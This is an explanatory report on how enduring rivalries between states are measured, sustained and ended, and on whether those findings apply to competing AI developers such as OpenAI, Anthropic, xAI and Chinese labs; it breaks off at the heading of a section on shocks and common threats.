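# How Enduring Rivalries End, and Whether Rival AI Developers Can Cooperate on Safety

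## What an enduring rivalry is, how it begins and why it lasts

An enduring rivalry is a long relationship of repeated hostility between the same two states. India and Pakistan have been rivals since 1947, the United States and the Soviet Union were rivals for most of the Cold War, and France and Germany had one rivalry, or two by some counts, that lasted until the middle of the twentieth century. Political scientists began to study such pairs as a class in the 1990s because a fairly small number of them account for most conflict between states. *Perceptions of Rivalry*, an article on how students understand the subject, attributes about two-thirds of all wars and other disputes between states to these rivals.

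Some of these rivalries end while others last for generations, and the reasons now matter for artificial intelligence too. A handful of companies are competing to build the most capable AI models, and so are the United States and China. Anyone who wants these competitors to cooperate on safety would like to know what led older rivals to cooperate. Whether the comparison holds depends on what the research on states has measured.

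In this report, "ending" can mean three things. A rivalry may terminate, meaning the two sides stop treating each other as enemies. It may de-escalate, which is what political scientists call it when hostility falls and stays lower, whether or not the rivalry later ends. Or the two sides may cooperate on one shared danger while still competing over everything else, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they signed arms control treaties during the Cold War. A finding about termination may not apply to de-escalation or to cooperation between continuing rivals.

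Informed observers have often failed to predict these changes. In *How Rivalries End*, Rasler, Thompson and Ganguly (2013) recall that analysts and policymakers assumed for decades that the division between East and West would last, and that its collapse surprised nearly everyone, including the participants. This is a fair argument for collecting and counting many cases, as most of this literature does, though counting them is harder than it sounds.

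### Which pairs of states count

The basic unit in the study of enduring rivalries is the militarized interstate dispute, an episode in which one state threatens, displays or uses military force against another. Naval blockades and ultimatums backed by troops at the border count, but tariffs and insulting speeches do not. Scholars have a catalogue of these disputes going back to 1816, and the simplest way to find rivalries is to look for pairs of states that appear in it repeatedly as opponents.

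In *War and Peace in International Rivalry*, Diehl and Goertz count 1,166 rivalries from 1816 to 1992, most of which ended after a clash or two. They call a rivalry enduring only if it includes at least six disputes over at least twenty years. Sixty-three rivalries, a little over 5 percent, meet that standard.

*The New Rivalry Dataset* (Klein, Goertz and Diehl, 2006) extended the collection to 2001 and gave more weight to whether disputes were linked, a requirement the first version had left mostly implicit. Two states that quarrel over fishing in 1890 and over a coup in 1905 have had two disputes, but not obviously one rivalry. The new list has 290 entries, compared with the earlier 63, because it includes pairs with as few as three linked disputes. D. Scott Bennett, who has built several rivalry lists, requires five disputes over 25 years with a clear issue connecting them.

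Pairs get onto lists of this kind by clashing often, so finding that the listed pairs clash often isn't much of a discovery. India and Pakistan, for example, have been in a militarized dispute for roughly 70 percent of their existence as neighbours. Explaining this by saying that they are rivals is circular, because the disputes are the reason for calling them rivals.

William Thompson identifies rivalries from diplomatic history rather than from disputes. He defines a strategic rivalry as a relationship in which two states see each other as competitors, threats and enemies. The evidence is what their leaders say and do, such as how they write about the other side in dispatches and which country their military exercises seem to be aimed at. Two states can meet this definition without ever fighting, and fighting does not by itself make them rivals. The United States occupied Haiti, for example,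 and Klein and colleagues include the pair in their list, but Thompson leaves it out because Washington never regarded Haiti as a threat.

The perceptual approach also counts pairs of states that expect to fight, take precautions against it, and never do. A list of disputes leaves these pairs out, though they are the cases in which the precautions may have worked. For this reason, the *CBM Dataset Manual*, a University of Tübingen guide to data on confidence-building measures, starts from Thompson's list.

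| List | What puts a pair on it | Period | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diehl and Goertz | six disputes over twenty years | 1816–1992 | 63 |
| Klein and colleagues | three or more linked disputes | 1816–2001 | 290 |
| Thompson's list of 2001 | leaders' perceptions | since 1816 | 173 |
| Thompson's latest list, with two co-authors | leaders' perceptions | 1494–2020 | 264 |

The lists do not agree well. Cox (2010), in *Why Enduring Rivalries Do—or Don't—End*, reports that Colaresi, Rasler and Thompson compared six of them and found only 23 rivalries on all six. Some of the mismatches are partial (the same two countries with different dates), but 23 is still small beside 290. Cox sensibly studies cases that nearly everybody accepts. Three of the four, Israel's rivalries with Egypt and Syria and Peru's with Ecuador, are on every list in the comparison.

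The perceptual lists have a weakness of their own because they depend on a historian's judgement. Another scholar would find it much harder to check a judgement about what Chilean ministers thought of Peru in 1905 than to count the disputes between the two countries again.

### When a rivalry counts as over

Most researchers who count disputes consider a rivalry over once two states have gone long enough without one, ten years in the simplest version and somewhat more in others. They then date the end to the last dispute. The rule is easy to apply, but researchers using it can't identify an ending until at least a decade later, and they can't distinguish a settled rivalry from a dormant one.

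To deal with this, Bennett also requires the two governments to resolve the issue that divided them or drop their claims. By this standard, the rivalry between Egypt and Israel ended with their 1979 peace treaty. Israel and Syria have had a disengagement agreement since 1974, and by 2010 Cox could describe their rivalry as less intense than it once was, but they had not signed a peace agreement. Ten quiet years would end that rivalry under the silence rule but not under Bennett's. In the terms used here, it had de-escalated without terminating.

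France and Germany show how much the choice of list can matter for a single pair. Thompson and David Dreyer, in their 2012 handbook, treat France and Prussia (later Germany) as one continuous rivalry from 1756 to 1955. A silence rule, which ends a rivalry after a long enough gap between disputes, splits the same history in two. The first rivalry can't start in 1756, because the catalogue of disputes begins in 1816. It ends after the war scare of 1887, because the two governments then avoided serious disputes with each other until the Moroccan crises that preceded the First World War. The second rivalry ends with the last dispute in 1945, ten years before Thompson and Dreyer's end date. A researcher who wants to know what ended the Franco-German rivalry would therefore look for one cause in the late 1880s and another in 1945 under the silence rule, but for a single cause in the mid-1950s under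 Thompson and Dreyer's dates.

The American and Russian case is almost as bad. Thompson and Dreyer list one rivalry from 1945 to 1989 and a new one from 2007. Thompson, Sakuwa and Suhas (2021), in *Analyzing Strategic Rivalries in World Politics*, also separate the two, and explain why. During the Cold War, each superpower was the other's principal rival. Now Russia sees the United States as its main rival, whereas the United States sees China as its own. A count of disputes would miss this difference, and a single clash at the right time in the 1990s could make the two periods count as one rivalry.

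These disagreements affect what the statistics can show about causes. In *Integrating and Testing Models of Rivalry Duration*, Bennett (1998) found that the results for political shocks (sudden large changes such as a world war or a civil war) and for security concerns depended on how he measured them. Cox likewise complains that some conclusions in the wider literature reverse when the period under study changes. So it's reasonable to trust a finding more when it holds across several lists, and to be wary of one that depends on a particular end date.

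### How long rivalries last

A simple average is the wrong way to measure how long rivalries last, because many haven't ended. Thompson and Dreyer's list gives every ongoing rivalry an end date of 2010 because the list stops there. Treating 2010 as the year they ended would make them look shorter than they are. Leaving them out would be worse, since the longest-lasting rivalries are the most likely to be still going.

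Researchers therefore use the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that something happens, given that it has not happened yet. If 100 rivalries reach their twentieth year and 4 of them end in the following year, the hazard rate for that year is 4 percent. If 6 of the remaining 96 end in the year after, the hazard rate is 6 out of 96, or 6.25 percent. Researchers count an unfinished rivalry in each year they observed it and then drop it, so they don't have to guess how it turned out.

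A constant hazard rate of 3 percent a year would leave half of a group of rivalries alive after about 23 years. But there is no particular reason why it should be constant, and whether it rises or falls is one of the more interesting things to know about rivalries. Bennett estimated a model with the following form, named after the engineer Waloddi Weibull:

$$h(t) = \frac{p}{\lambda}\left(\frac{t}{\lambda}\right)^{p-1}$$

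Here $t$ is the age of the rivalry, $\lambda$ sets the general time scale, and $p$ determines how the hazard rate changes with age. If $p=1$, the age term disappears and an old rivalry is as likely to end this year as a young one. If $p$ is above 1, the rate rises with age. With $p=2$, for example, a rivalry of forty years is twice as likely to end in a given year as one of twenty. If $p$ is below 1, the rate falls with age. In the model, other conditions, such as a change of regime, can also raise or lower the rate from year to year.

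Bennett analyzed 63 enduring rivalries and found that the chance of one ending in the coming year (the hazard rate) rises strongly the longer it has gone on. Diehl and Goertz also count 63 enduring rivalries, but Bennett used different rules to select them. Domestic politics and the importance of the issue at stake were the most likely causes of ending, though some of the statistical relationships differed before and after the Second World War.

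Such a result could be an artefact of how rivalries are selected and timed. If a rivalry must last 25 years to get into the sample, and its length is counted from the first dispute, then no rivalry in the sample can end in its first 25 years. The hazard rate is zero for that period by construction and then jumps. Bennett's earlier work did count from the first dispute. In the 1998 paper, according to Cox, a rivalry begins only once the two states have had the required number of disputes, which removes most of the problem. The rise that Bennett reports is therefore mainly a rise among rivalries that had already qualified.

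Rivalries vary enormously in length. About 95 percent of those in Diehl and Goertz's count never become enduring. The researchers' definition requires enduring rivalries to last at least twenty years, so any "typical" length for them partly reflects that minimum. The American-Soviet rivalry lasted 45 years by Thompson and Dreyer's dates. The longest rivalry on their list, between Austria and France, ran for 425 years, from 1494 to 1918, and may have been longer because the list begins in 1494. The seven longest on the list are all between European great powers.

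### How rivalries begin

A pair of states is labeled an "enduring" rivalry only after twenty or twenty-five years of trouble, long after the interesting decisions have been made. In *The Evolution of Interstate Rivalry*, Hensel (1996) objected that researchers had concentrated on rivalries already under way and so could say little about how two adversaries come to treat each other as long-term rivals. Hensel proposed starting with any pair that has had a dispute and asking at each point what makes another one likely.

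Rivalries are most often about territory, which is the main issue in 89 of the 197 rivalries in Thompson and Dreyer's handbook. Another 65 are primarily positional, with the two sides competing for rank or influence. Ideology is the main issue in 30, and the remaining 13, all in Central and East Africa, are primarily about governments meddling in each other's internal affairs. Many rivalries involve more than one of these issues. East and West Germany, for example, disagreed first about economic and political systems, then about standing, then about territory.

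A territorial claim and a rivalry frequently begin at the same time. Researchers have found it uncommon for two states to claim the same land first, then have a militarized dispute, and come to see each other as rivals only after enough disputes. India and Pakistan, for example, were enemies from the start. Partition created both states in 1947 along a badly drawn border, and war followed at once. Upheavals like partition, which political scientists call shocks, often accompany the start of a rivalry as well as its end.

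### Lock-in or build-up

Once a rivalry exists, why does it go on? Two accounts dominate the literature, and they disagree about what happens in the early years.

Diehl and Goertz borrow their model of rivalry from "punctuated equilibrium", the theory in evolutionary biology that species stay much the same for very long periods and then change quickly. On this view, two rivals settle early into a stable level of hostility. Individual disputes may be more or less hostile than usual, but the level itself doesn't drift, and ordinary diplomacy doesn't change it. The rivalry ends when something large breaks the conditions that sustained it.

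In Hensel's account, two states become rivals gradually rather than settling into rivalry early. Each dispute has lasting effects, such as a grievance, a lost province or a more suspicious general staff, that make another dispute more likely. Hensel tested this with statistical models of recurrence and case studies, and found that a dispute's outcome, the issue at stake, the balance of strength and whether both states were democracies all affect whether another dispute follows. But as the record of conflict grows, the two adversaries become entrenched, further conflict becomes more likely, and these conditions are less able to end the rivalry.

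If hostility builds from one dispute to the next, the worst violence should tend to come late in a rivalry. Klein and colleagues found that most wars come at or near the beginning. This is good evidence for lock-in, but it isn't decisive. A war may itself create the hostility between two states, and a defender of build-up can say that the disputes that follow become more frequent, not larger. Goertz, Jones and Diehl (2005), in *Maintenance Processes in International Rivalries*, examine how rivalries persist through recurring conflict and stalemate, in which a dispute stops without either side having won or conceded anything. Stalemate fits either account, because it leaves the original issue unresolved, which keeps the level of hostility stable, but also gives both sides another failure to resent.

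Bennett finds a rising hazard rate, meaning that rivalries become easier to end as they age, and neither account explains this well. Shocks aside, an old rivalry should be about as hard to end as a young one under lock-in, and harder under build-up. The mismatch probably arises partly because Bennett and Hensel studied different stages of the same process. Hensel follows pairs from their first dispute, when most are about to drop out and a few are about to become serious, while Bennett's pairs have already become serious. The first several disputes could well entrench a rivalry, with the burden of maintaining it starting to weaken it decades later, but this is a conjecture and should not be given much weight.

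### Who benefits from keeping it going

Governments contain people who want different things, which both accounts so far overlook by treating a state as one person with a long memory. Some of these people benefit from having an enemy. A general gets a larger budget, and a politician who has built a career on opposing a rival state has little to gain from reconciling with it. An opponent who proposes reconciliation can expect to be accused of surrender.

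Cox uses this to explain why rivalries persist. Leaders want above all to stay in office, and in a settled rivalry the hawks are strong enough to punish anyone who softens the policy. This arrangement is stable as long as the rivalry places little burden on the country. It becomes vulnerable when a government fails badly abroad and at home at the same time, because only then do supporters of the old policy lose enough standing for others to try something else. One failure is usually not enough, since a government with a healthy economy can withstand a humiliation abroad, and one with a weak economy may see no connection between its troubles and its foreign policy.

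Peru in the 1920s is Cox's most instructive case for persistence, because the same president's government settled with Chile but not with Ecuador. Peru had lost ground in its dispute with Ecuador when Ecuador ceded to Colombia land that Peru claimed. Peru then made a deal with Colombia and got much of that land. Ecuador began to soften its position after a revolution in 1925, but by then Peru had much of what it wanted and saw no reason to make concessions for more. Ecuadorian politics were also too unstable for any diplomatic effort to last, and the rivalry went on into the 1990s. A softer position on one side is therefore not enough, and Cox presents the double failure as a necessary condition, not a sufficient one. Four cases in two regions can't firmly establish even that, but they do offer a mechanism, which by Cox's account the large statistical studies mostly lack.

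Cox cites work by Chiozza and Goemans which found that leaders at high risk of losing office are less likely to start a war than secure ones, whatever the type of regime. This contradicts a popular version of the domestic argument, which holds that leaders in trouble at home pick fights abroad to distract people. If the finding is right, leaders may well benefit from an existing rivalry without being inclined to inflame it when they are weak, and a weak leader is in some respects less dangerous to face than a secure one.

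Rivals can also misread each other. A government that doesn't know how much its opponent can bear may make threats to find out, and in data on coercive threats, rivals issue them most often when they are uncertain. In Maoz and Mor's model of rivalry, which Cox discusses, states can learn from each round, but Maoz and Mor conclude that they often learn the wrong lesson.

### Could it all be chance?

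Gartzke and Simon questioned whether enduring rivalries need explaining at all in their 1999 article "Hot Hand", named after the belief among basketball fans that a player who has just scored several times is more likely to score again. They argued that a run of disputes, like a run of baskets, can come from chance alone, and that a scholar who searches two centuries of records for pairs of states with many disputes is certain to find some.

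Chance alone can make some pairs of states look just like enduring rivals. Suppose 1,000 pairs all have the same small chance of a dispute at any moment, averaging one every ten years, and no dispute affects the next. Over twenty years the average pair has two disputes. The chance that a given pair has six or more is about 1.7 percent, so around 17 of the 1,000 pairs will reach a threshold of six purely by luck.

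But the result depends heavily on the assumed rate of disputes. At an average of one every twenty years, fewer than one pair of states in a thousand would reach six disputes. At one every five years, more than a fifth would, but two states that clash that often plainly have some standing reason to, so "luck" is a poor description. Most pairs of states have never had a dispute at all, so the rate can't be the same for every pair. The serious form of the objection is therefore that some pairs are more prone to conflict than others, perhaps because they share a border or both claim a river, but that no single dispute makes another more likely.

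Defenders of the concept have several replies. Klein and colleagues explicitly require that disputes be linked, which excludes runs of unrelated incidents. The perceptual lists don't depend on runs of disputes at all. There is also direct evidence that history matters. Hensel finds that conflict becomes more likely as the record of disputes lengthens. Colaresi and Thompson's 2002 reply to Gartzke and Simon, "Hot Spots or Hot Hands?", argues from data on international crises that earlier crises between rivals raise the risk of later ones.

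The evidence that past disputes cause later ones is weaker than it looks, however. Suppose half of all pairs of states have a 2 percent chance of a dispute each year and the other half have a 20 percent chance, and that these chances never change. The average chance is 11 percent, but among pairs that had a dispute last year it is about 18 percent, because most of those pairs belong to the higher-risk half. A statistician who didn't know about the two halves would wrongly conclude that one dispute makes another more likely. Controls for borders, issues and relative strength, like those Hensel used, reduce this error, but they can't account for differences that nobody measured.

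Rivalries probably last both because the underlying dispute persists and because past fighting makes further fighting more likely. The relative weight of these causes matters for anyone trying to end a rivalry. If two states fight only because of a river, a year without a crisis doesn't make the next crisis less likely, and the only lasting remedy is an agreement about the river. If they fight partly because they fought before, each crisis they avoid makes the next a little less likely, so preventing crises is worthwhile even while the river remains in dispute.

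## Whether competing AI developers are rivals in this sense

Two AI companies can't have a militarized dispute, so a researcher who identifies rivalries by counting disputes would never list them. Thompson's definition could include them because it depends on how leaders see each other. Together, the two approaches give four tests for a pair of developers, which are whether the same two keep facing each other, whether they repeatedly commit hostile acts, whether they expect more such acts, and whether each regards the other as a threat.

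For companies, a hostile act can reasonably be defined as one whose main purpose is to damage the other company, rather than as a use of force. Examples include a lawsuit, an accusation of dishonesty, spending against the other company's political allies, or a campaign to hire away its staff. Releasing a better product also hurts a competitor, but if that counted, every pair of firms selling the same thing would be rivals.

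### OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, announced in December 2020 that he was leaving with six colleagues. Kevin Roose reconstructed the split for *The Atlantic* from more than 150 interviews. According to 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026), a Chinese account of Roose's article, OpenAI removed the seven from the meeting and immediately cut off their email and laptops. The two sides also negotiated how many employees Amodei could take, how long neither would recruit from the other, and whether they could criticise each other in public.

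The quarrel began before the split. 龙's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, which draws on the same article, describes a December 2017 email in which Amodei objected to a plan to auction rights to OpenAI's future technology to governments. He thought the auction would speed up an arms race. OpenAI told *The Atlantic* that it had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most work) to any country.

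For the next five years the two companies competed hard, but they were fairly polite and not hostile. According to Reuters' *OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, heard in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and told employees to rush out a competing one. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later. Goldman (2026) recalls in *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash* that OpenAI generally avoided naming Anthropic in public, and that Anthropic talked mostly about its own principles.

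The restraint ended in February 2026, when Anthropic bought Super Bowl advertisements mocking OpenAI's plan to put advertising in ChatGPT, with headlines such as "Betrayal". Altman called them "clearly dishonest". At a summit in India the same month, Altman and Amodei did not join hands for a group photograph. According to Kanchwala's *'India's AI Summit Was Extremely Disorganised'*, Amodei said that the organisers had suddenly asked everyone to pose and that it would be silly to put much weight on the picture.

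The quarrel over military contracts at the end of that month was more serious. Anthropic had failed to reach an agreement with the Pentagon, and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, said he was declaring the company a "supply chain risk". OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal. In a leaked memo to employees, Amodei called many of Altman's comments "straight up lies", Goldman (2026) reports in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*. In April, OpenAI's chief revenue officer told employees that Anthropic's financial figures were inflated, according to Reuters. Anthropic counts everything customers pay as revenue, including the share it later passes to partners such as Amazon, while OpenAI subtracts its partner's share first. Anthropic replied that it follows established accounting practice.

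In the elections that followed, leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI funded opposing sides. In a Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress on June 23, groups favouring AI regulation spent $19 million supporting Alex Bores, a state assemblyman, and a group called Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Bores lost to a candidate who promised much the same regulation. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) treats this as a fight between the two companies, which is only partly right. Leading the Future's named donors include Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, but not OpenAI itself. Anthropic did give $20 million to the main group on the other side, Public First Action, but an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office reports that the group may use the money only to educate the public. The same article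 mentions donations to Public First Action from OpenAI employees. But Amodei personally gave $1 million to an affiliated group that can spend on elections, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic therefore each see the other as a rival, and they have competed continuously since the split. There have been hostile acts between them, but these were mild and mostly fell within a few months of 2026. Neither company appears to have sued the other. The political groups have raised far more than they have spent, which is some evidence that both sides expect more hostility. Still, a sceptic could fairly describe the whole record as only half a year of bad relations between two firms preparing to sell shares.

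### OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company

Musk's record is longer and includes more litigation. He helped found OpenAI in 2015 and put in $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He and Altman fell out nearly a decade ago, according to Michigan Public (2026). He founded his own AI company, xAI, in 2023 and has since merged it with SpaceX, his rocket company. In February 2025 he led a group of investors that offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit controlling OpenAI, but OpenAI's board refused.

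Three lawsuits make up most of the record:

- In 2024 Musk sued OpenAI and Altman for turning a charity into a money-making business. On May 18, 2026 a jury took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed. The jury never considered whether the accusations were true. Musk called this a technicality and said he would appeal, as reported in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026).
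- In August 2025 xAI and X Corp., Musk's social media company, sued Apple and OpenAI for conspiring against competition in AI. A judge in Texas refused to dismiss the case that November, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Apple Lose Bid to Toss Musk xAI Suit Over Competition* (2025). In August 2026 it was still waiting for trial, which the judge had put on a docket beginning October 19.
- In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI for hiring its staff in order to steal its secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 because xAI had pointed to eight departing employees but not to "any misconduct by OpenAI", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). She dismissed an amended version for good on June 15, holding that asking new employees about their old work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI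 Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

This pair meets the criteria of repeated hostility and expected future hostility more clearly than OpenAI and Anthropic do. Mutual threat is harder to establish, since nearly all the recorded attacks come from Musk's side. However, The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* reports that OpenAI countersued in April 2025 and that its lawyers told the jury Musk's suit was a tactic to slow a competitor, which he denied. It is also unclear who the opponents are, because the quarrel is several years older than xAI and Musk might well keep suing if he sold the company. Austria and France stayed rivals for four centuries under dozens of rulers, but nobody knows whether this rivalry would survive a single change of leader.

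### From states to companies

Suppose both pairs count as rivalries. To conclude that what ended rivalries between states would also end these, one has to accept something like the following premises:

1. Hostility between companies works in roughly the way that hostility between states does.
2. Both sides will still exist, as separate parties, when the rivalry ends.
3. No authority stands above the two sides.
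4. Each side has its own people and its own money.
5. The two sides are free to make whatever agreement they like.
6. The companies have been rivals long enough for the comparison to mean anything.

States arm because they fear attack, and their arming frightens the other side. Companies don't fear invasion, but they do speed up because a competitor might get ahead, as with the hurried release of ChatGPT. Competition can also make them less cautious. Early in 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs when it holds back a model. According to Goldman, the company would no longer unilaterally stop developing a model merely because it did not yet know how to make it safe. AI developers therefore react to each other much as rival states do, but from fear of falling behind rather than fear of violence.

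Companies disappear far more easily than states, since they can run out of money or accept a buyout. Tanisha Fazal's *State Death* (2007) counts 66 deaths among 207 states since 1816, but violent deaths have become very rare since 1945. Suppose that each year a pair of rival companies has a 5 percent chance of reconciling and a 10 percent chance that one of them fails or gets bought. Then two-thirds of the rivalries that end will do so because a company failed or was bought, and statistics that combine all endings will mostly reflect those events rather than reconciliation.

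The premise about authority is plainly false. A court can end a lawsuit whether or not the parties have reconciled, and a government can switch off a product. The commentator Masnick (2026) recounts that Anthropic shut down access to two newly released models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 12, 2026, after the Trump administration imposed export controls on them. No one has this kind of power over India or Pakistan. But an authority with power over two rivals may not want to reconcile them. In the Pentagon dispute, the government made matters worse by giving one company a contract while punishing the other. The jury in Musk's case ended the suit without addressing the grievance, an outcome familiar from research on stalemates between states.

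The companies are also less separate than states. Jan Leike, who had led safety research at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in 2024. The two companies share investors (University of Georgia, *OpenAI and Anthropic May Be Rivals, but Investors Aren’t Picking Sides*), and Microsoft, a major shareholder in OpenAI, agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Some banks are working on both companies' share offerings, and Reuters reports that executives at each company have pressed them for news of the other's plans. Anthropic also rents computing capacity from Musk's SpaceX.

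An investor with money in both companies has a reason to want them to compete less intensely, and there is some evidence that such investors do reduce competition. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu found in 2018 that American air fares were 3 to 7 percent higher because the airlines had so many large shareholders in common, though other economists dispute the result. But higher fares benefit shareholders directly, and slower, safer AI development may not. Investors also aren't reliable allies. By Masnick's account, Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, alerted the government to the weakness behind the June export controls.

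Competition law bars companies from one of the most common ways states make peace, which is to divide what they are fighting over. Two governments can split a disputed province, but two American companies that divided up their customers would be committing a crime. Even agreements about staff are risky. In 2010 the Justice Department sued Apple, Google and four other companies over promises not to cold-call each other's employees, and they settled by agreeing to stop. Common safety tests are much easier to defend than a promise to build more slowly, which a court might see as an agreement to restrict output. Altman, one of several industry leaders who called for slower development in September 2026, said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He is probably right about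 steps a company takes alone, but it is less certain that a company could act with a competitor without an exemption.

Finally, these rivalries fall far short of Diehl and Goertz's twenty-year minimum. By August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had been rivals for less than six years, and xAI was about three years old. The speed of AI development probably does not change how long grudges and careers last or how long people take to trust each other, even if six years of product releases involve as many encounters as several decades of border incidents.

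### How rivalries between companies end

Nobody seems to have built a catalogue of company rivalries like the one for militarized disputes. The evidence is a collection of cases, and people tend to remember the dramatic ones.

Some rivals merge, as Musk's payments company, X.com, and its competitor Confinity did in early 2000. Both were spending heavily to attract the same customers, and the combined company became PayPal. The merger immediately ended the competition between them, but some of the conflict continued inside the new company, where colleagues removed Musk as chief executive later that year.

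A company's exit from a market does not always end its conflict with a competitor. Microsoft's web browser drove out Netscape's in the late 1990s, and AOL bought what remained of Netscape. AOL sued Microsoft in 2002, well after the competition had stopped mattering, and collected $750 million in a settlement the following year.

Companies can also reach a truce without discussing one. *Living by the "Golden Rule"* (Evans and Kessides, 1994) found that airlines charged more on routes where they faced competitors they also met on many other routes. An airline that cuts its fare on one route can expect retaliation on another, so it avoids the cut. OpenAI and Anthropic also meet in several markets, including coding tools and business software. But this kind of truce depends on companies expecting to keep competing. A developer has little reason to worry about later retaliation if it expects that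 the first company to build a vastly more capable system will win for good.

The dispute between Apple and Google is the most useful case, because it was bitter and both companies survived it. Google's chief executive sat on Apple's board until 2009. After phones running Google's Android software began to compete with the iPhone, Apple's Steve Jobs told his biographer, Walter Isaacson, that he was willing to wage "thermonuclear war" over what he considered theft. Apple and the phone maker Motorola sued each other over patents in October 2010. Google then bought Motorola's phone business for $12.5 billion, largely for its patents, and became a direct party to the lawsuits in 2012.

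Neither side could win. In June 2012 a federal judge threw out the main American case because neither company had shown that it deserved damages or an order blocking the other's products. In January 2014 Google agreed to sell the phone business, though it kept most of the patents. An appeals court revived the case that April, which made years more litigation likely, and on May 16 the two companies announced that they were dropping all of the roughly twenty lawsuits between them. They also said they would work together on some parts of patent reform, but they did not license their patents to each other.

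So the rivalry cooled without ending, and iPhones and Android phones compete as hard as ever. Apple kept suing Samsung, the largest maker of Android phones, until 2018. Throughout the rivalry, even during the worst of the lawsuits, Google paid Apple to make Google the default search engine on the iPhone, and by 2022 the payment had reached $20 billion a year.

One settlement is limited evidence. Jobs had died in 2011, Google was leaving the phone-making business, and the lawyers were expensive, and we can't tell from the case which of these mattered most. Patent disputes are also easy to settle, since companies can put a price on patents. Amodei has said he left OpenAI because of a lack of trust and differing values, which a licence fee would not resolve.

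### Which findings carry over

The statistics on rivalries between states do not apply to AI companies. Bennett's rising hazard rate describes rivalries that had already lasted many years, and no AI company has a rivalry of that kind. Few rivalries between states become enduring, but this is no reason to expect the same of AI companies. Most pairs of states whose rivalries did not endure had no reason to meet again, while OpenAI and Anthropic compete in the market every day.

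Cox's argument that states reconsider a rivalry after failing both abroad and at home needs changing before it can apply to companies. A company that fails both in the market and financially may not survive long enough to reconsider its rivalry, or a new owner may make that decision. A milder version of the argument may hold for a company rich enough to survive a bad year, but Cox's four cases are all states, so they can't show whether it does.

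Findings about people and information apply better to AI developers. In companies, as in governments, someone usually benefits from having an enemy. According to Reuters, OpenAI's revenue chief criticised Anthropic's accounts partly to reassure staff whom Anthropic's growth had demoralised. Companies can also misread their rivals, as states do. A company that doesn't know how far along its competitor is may rush because of a rumour, as OpenAI did in 2022. Selling shares to the public will force both companies to disclose more about their finances, though not necessarily about their unreleased models.

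With AI developers, it is just as hard to tell old grudges from lasting reasons for conflict. If Altman and Amodei became friends, their companies would still be selling the same thing to the same customers. A personal reconciliation might end the accusations without making the companies hurry any less, and the hurry probably matters more for safety.

### American and Chinese developers

The findings on rivalries between states apply to the United States and China about as well as they apply to any states, because the premises that fail for companies mostly hold for these two governments. Neither country can buy the other, no court has authority over them, and their record of rivalry spans decades. Thompson and Dreyer list two rivalries between them, one from 1949 to 1972 and another that began in 1996. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage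 and colleagues, 2025) treats competition over advanced AI as one part of a wider contest between the two countries.

Whether the developers themselves are rivals is less clear. Their main dispute is about copying through distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Companies routinely distill their own models, but in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with over 13 million attributed to MiniMax. In a letter to two senators dated June 10, it accused operators with links to Alibaba of another 28.8 million such exchanges between April 22 and June 5, according to the Reuters report carried by Euronext.

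All these figures come from Anthropic, which wants tighter export controls and can use the accusations to argue for them. Anthropic says that in some cases other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms, which makes the accusations somewhat more credible. But the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much a Chinese model gained from them.

More tellingly, a complaint about misuse of accounts became a dispute between two governments in roughly half a year. Fortune (2026) reports that in April the White House called Chinese distillation of American models "unacceptable" in a memo. After Moonshot released a strong new model, Kimi K3, on July 16, American accusations of copying followed, along with threats of investigations and sanctions. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charge and added that companies in both countries use distillation. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press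 Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, identifies this as the Chinese government's first direct reply to the accusations against Moonshot.

The developers on each side are not a bloc. In July, Google and OpenAI signed an open letter asking Washington not to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify and which come mostly from China. Anthropic was the only frontier developer to refuse, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), although Amodei said it had never called for a ban. There is also little sign that Moonshot or Alibaba regards Anthropic as an enemy, and if the accusations are right, they regard it as useful to their own work. The two governments pass all four tests, while their companies pass perhaps two: repeated hostile acts and the expectation of more.

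This affects who would have to join any agreement. A promise between OpenAI and Moonshot would be worth little if either company's government objected, and governments can't easily make promises about models that private companies build. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, propose a "cartel" of both leading states and leading companies, which would set standards for telling military AI systems from civilian ones.

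Even when the AI rivals are governments, most of the data on state rivalries come from a different kind of dispute. Governments compete over AI mainly for rank and influence, though there is also a territorial dispute over Taiwan. The positional rivalries in Thompson and Dreyer's handbook are therefore a better comparison than the territorial ones, but few of them involved two nuclear powers competing for first place in the world. The obvious precedent is the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, and scholars still disagree about why it ended.

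## Shocks and common threats

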